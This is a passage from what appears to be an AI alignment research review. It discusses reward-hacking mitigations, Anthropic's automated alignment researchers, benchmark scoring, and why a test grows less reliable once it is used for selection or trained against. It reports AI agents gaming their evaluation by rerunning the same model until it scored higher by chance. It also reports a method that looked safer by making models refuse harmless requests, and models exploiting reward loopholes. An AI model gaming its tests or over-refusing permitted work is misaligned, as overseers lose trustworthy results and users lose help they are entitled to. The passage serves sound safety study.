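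The contradiction has several possible explanations. The rival method may have been badly tuned, since Deng and colleagues say only that all methods share the same configuration unless otherwise stated. Ackermann and colleagues, in one of their other tests, searched for the best strength of each method for each model size. The loopholes also differ. Ackermann and colleagues warn that their method could favour a wrong solution if its reward is flat rather than sharply peaked, and a loophole that works on every problem might have a flat reward.

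The comparison by Deng and colleagues is also uneven because projection uses clean examples and the other mitigations don't. An arm that trains on the same clean examples and then continues with ordinary reinforcement learning would show how much of projection's benefit comes from the examples.

Mitigations are often tested narrowly because wider testing takes a lot of compute. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (2026) lists its single model and single main testbed as limitations and gives compute as the reason. Prompt KL regularization, trusted-direction projection and gradient regularization would be good candidates for a first cross-table of mitigations and environments, since each already has an environment where it works and nobody seems to have tested all three in the same study.

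### Automated researchers with fixed benchmarks

Anthropic's automated alignment researchers search over mitigations instead of environments, looking for ones that do well on a fixed set of tests. In the August 2026 study by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, teams of five AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on ten failures, including deception, sycophancy and reward hacking. Each agent proposed a method, used it to train a model of 2 to 7 billion parameters for about 30 minutes on one GPU, and received scores from a separate evaluator. For up to 48 hours, agents could read each other's results and try again.

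Each failure had three to five benchmarks. For each benchmark, the evaluator computed the share of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score that the method closed. For example, a rise from 0.4 to 0.7 closes half of the gap. The evaluator then took the geometric mean of these shares, which is zero if any benchmark fails to improve. A method that closes 90%, 90% and 0% of the gaps scores 0, while one that closes 40% of each scores 40. The same rule could be used to score a mitigation across environments, although one noisy result could reduce the score to zero.

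Chen and colleagues report that the share of the gap closed by the best methods ranged from 26% for sycophancy to 96% for reward hacking. They disqualified methods that significantly reduced scores in general knowledge, maths or instruction-following. With only 200 to 300 questions per test, this check would catch a collapse in ability but could miss drops of up to about 11 to 13 percentage points. Instruction-following scores fell for all ten winning methods, and five of them lost 9.5 to 12 points.

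The easiest way for a method to look safer was to make the model refuse more requests. In a week-long run with a 32-billion-parameter model and all ten failures scored together, the best method that passed every check scored 21.6. Another method got a better score of 48.0, but the researchers rejected it because the model refused too many harmless requests.

For each failure, the researchers held out one additional benchmark that the agents never saw. On these benchmarks, the top-ranked method beat the untrained model for all ten failures. The researchers then used the held-out scores to choose among the leading methods and ran a final test with Petri, a tool in which one model invents scenarios and then questions another model over several turns. The chosen methods did better than the untrained model for almost every failure and conversation length, and the improvement carried over to larger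 models.

Gains on a single benchmark did not generalize to others. When a team working on prompt injection (hidden instructions in the text a model reads) was scored on one benchmark, its best method closed 70.9% of the gap there. On two other prompt injection benchmarks, the method widened the gap by 11.9% and closed 2.0% of it, respectively. Teams working on jailbreaks had the same problem.

Doing better on several benchmarks also seemed to matter less near the top of the ranking. Petri rates deception from 1 to 10, and lower scores are safer. The untrained model scored 7.5, a method from the middle of the ranking scored 5.4, and the winner scored 5.7. The researchers audited only four methods for each of two failures, so they treat this as an open question.

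Chen and colleagues also compared the agents' best methods with ideas from 28 human researchers. The agents did better on all seven failures that the humans worked on, but the humans couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' score was the best of about 150 attempts. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that taking the best of so many noisy scores inflates the result, and they don't treat this as a direct comparison.

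They also didn't test whether the improvements last through extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks. A method that scores best on these benchmarks could still fail in an environment with a loophole, and a search over environments could test for this.

### Selecting with a test and training against it

A test becomes less reliable as researchers act on its results. There is a good argument that this happens much more slowly when they use the test to choose among finished models than when they train a model to pass it.

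Suppose 20% of the training methods on a list produce an aligned model, meaning one that behaves as its designers intend. A test passes 90% of aligned models and 15% of misaligned ones. Researchers pick methods at random, train a model with each, and keep the first that passes. The chance that it is aligned is

$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.9}{0.2 \times 0.9 + 0.8 \times 0.15} = 0.6$$

The chance stays at 60% however many models they reject, because each model comes from the same list and none has adapted to the test. If they train against the test instead, a misaligned model can learn to pass without becoming aligned. Passing is then weak evidence of alignment, and the chance could fall back towards 20%. The judges in the coding environment similarly became less accurate as the model trained against them.

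Selection still needs a decent test and some good methods to choose from. If only 2% of methods work and aligned models are twice as likely as misaligned ones to pass the test, a method whose model passes has about a 4% chance of working. The methods may also share a flaw, in which case trying more of them doesn't help much.

Repeated selection can also make a test less informative. Suppose researchers retest each model up to ten times and accept it if it passes once. If the test's errors are independent each time, a misaligned model passes 80% of the time, and the chance that an accepted model is aligned falls from 60% to 24%. Some of the automated researchers tried this. Of the 39 methods flagged for cheating, 26 were reruns of the same model to try to get a higher score by chance, and one of these reached the top three.

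Feedback weakens the argument further, because with enough of it, selection can start to resemble training against the test. Each of Anthropic's agents used earlier scores to design its next method instead of choosing at random from a fixed list. The teams with a single benchmark found methods that worked only on that benchmark, even though the evaluator hid the test questions and no model trained on them.

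This suggests keeping three sets of environments for mitigations. Developers can use the first as often as they like while designing and tuning, and the second sparingly to choose among finished mitigations. They should use the third only once, after freezing everything. If a mitigation fails there and they revise it in response, the third set has become part of development and they need a new one. A generator can easily supply more environments, but if it always plants the same kinds of loophole, the new set will miss the same problems as the old one.
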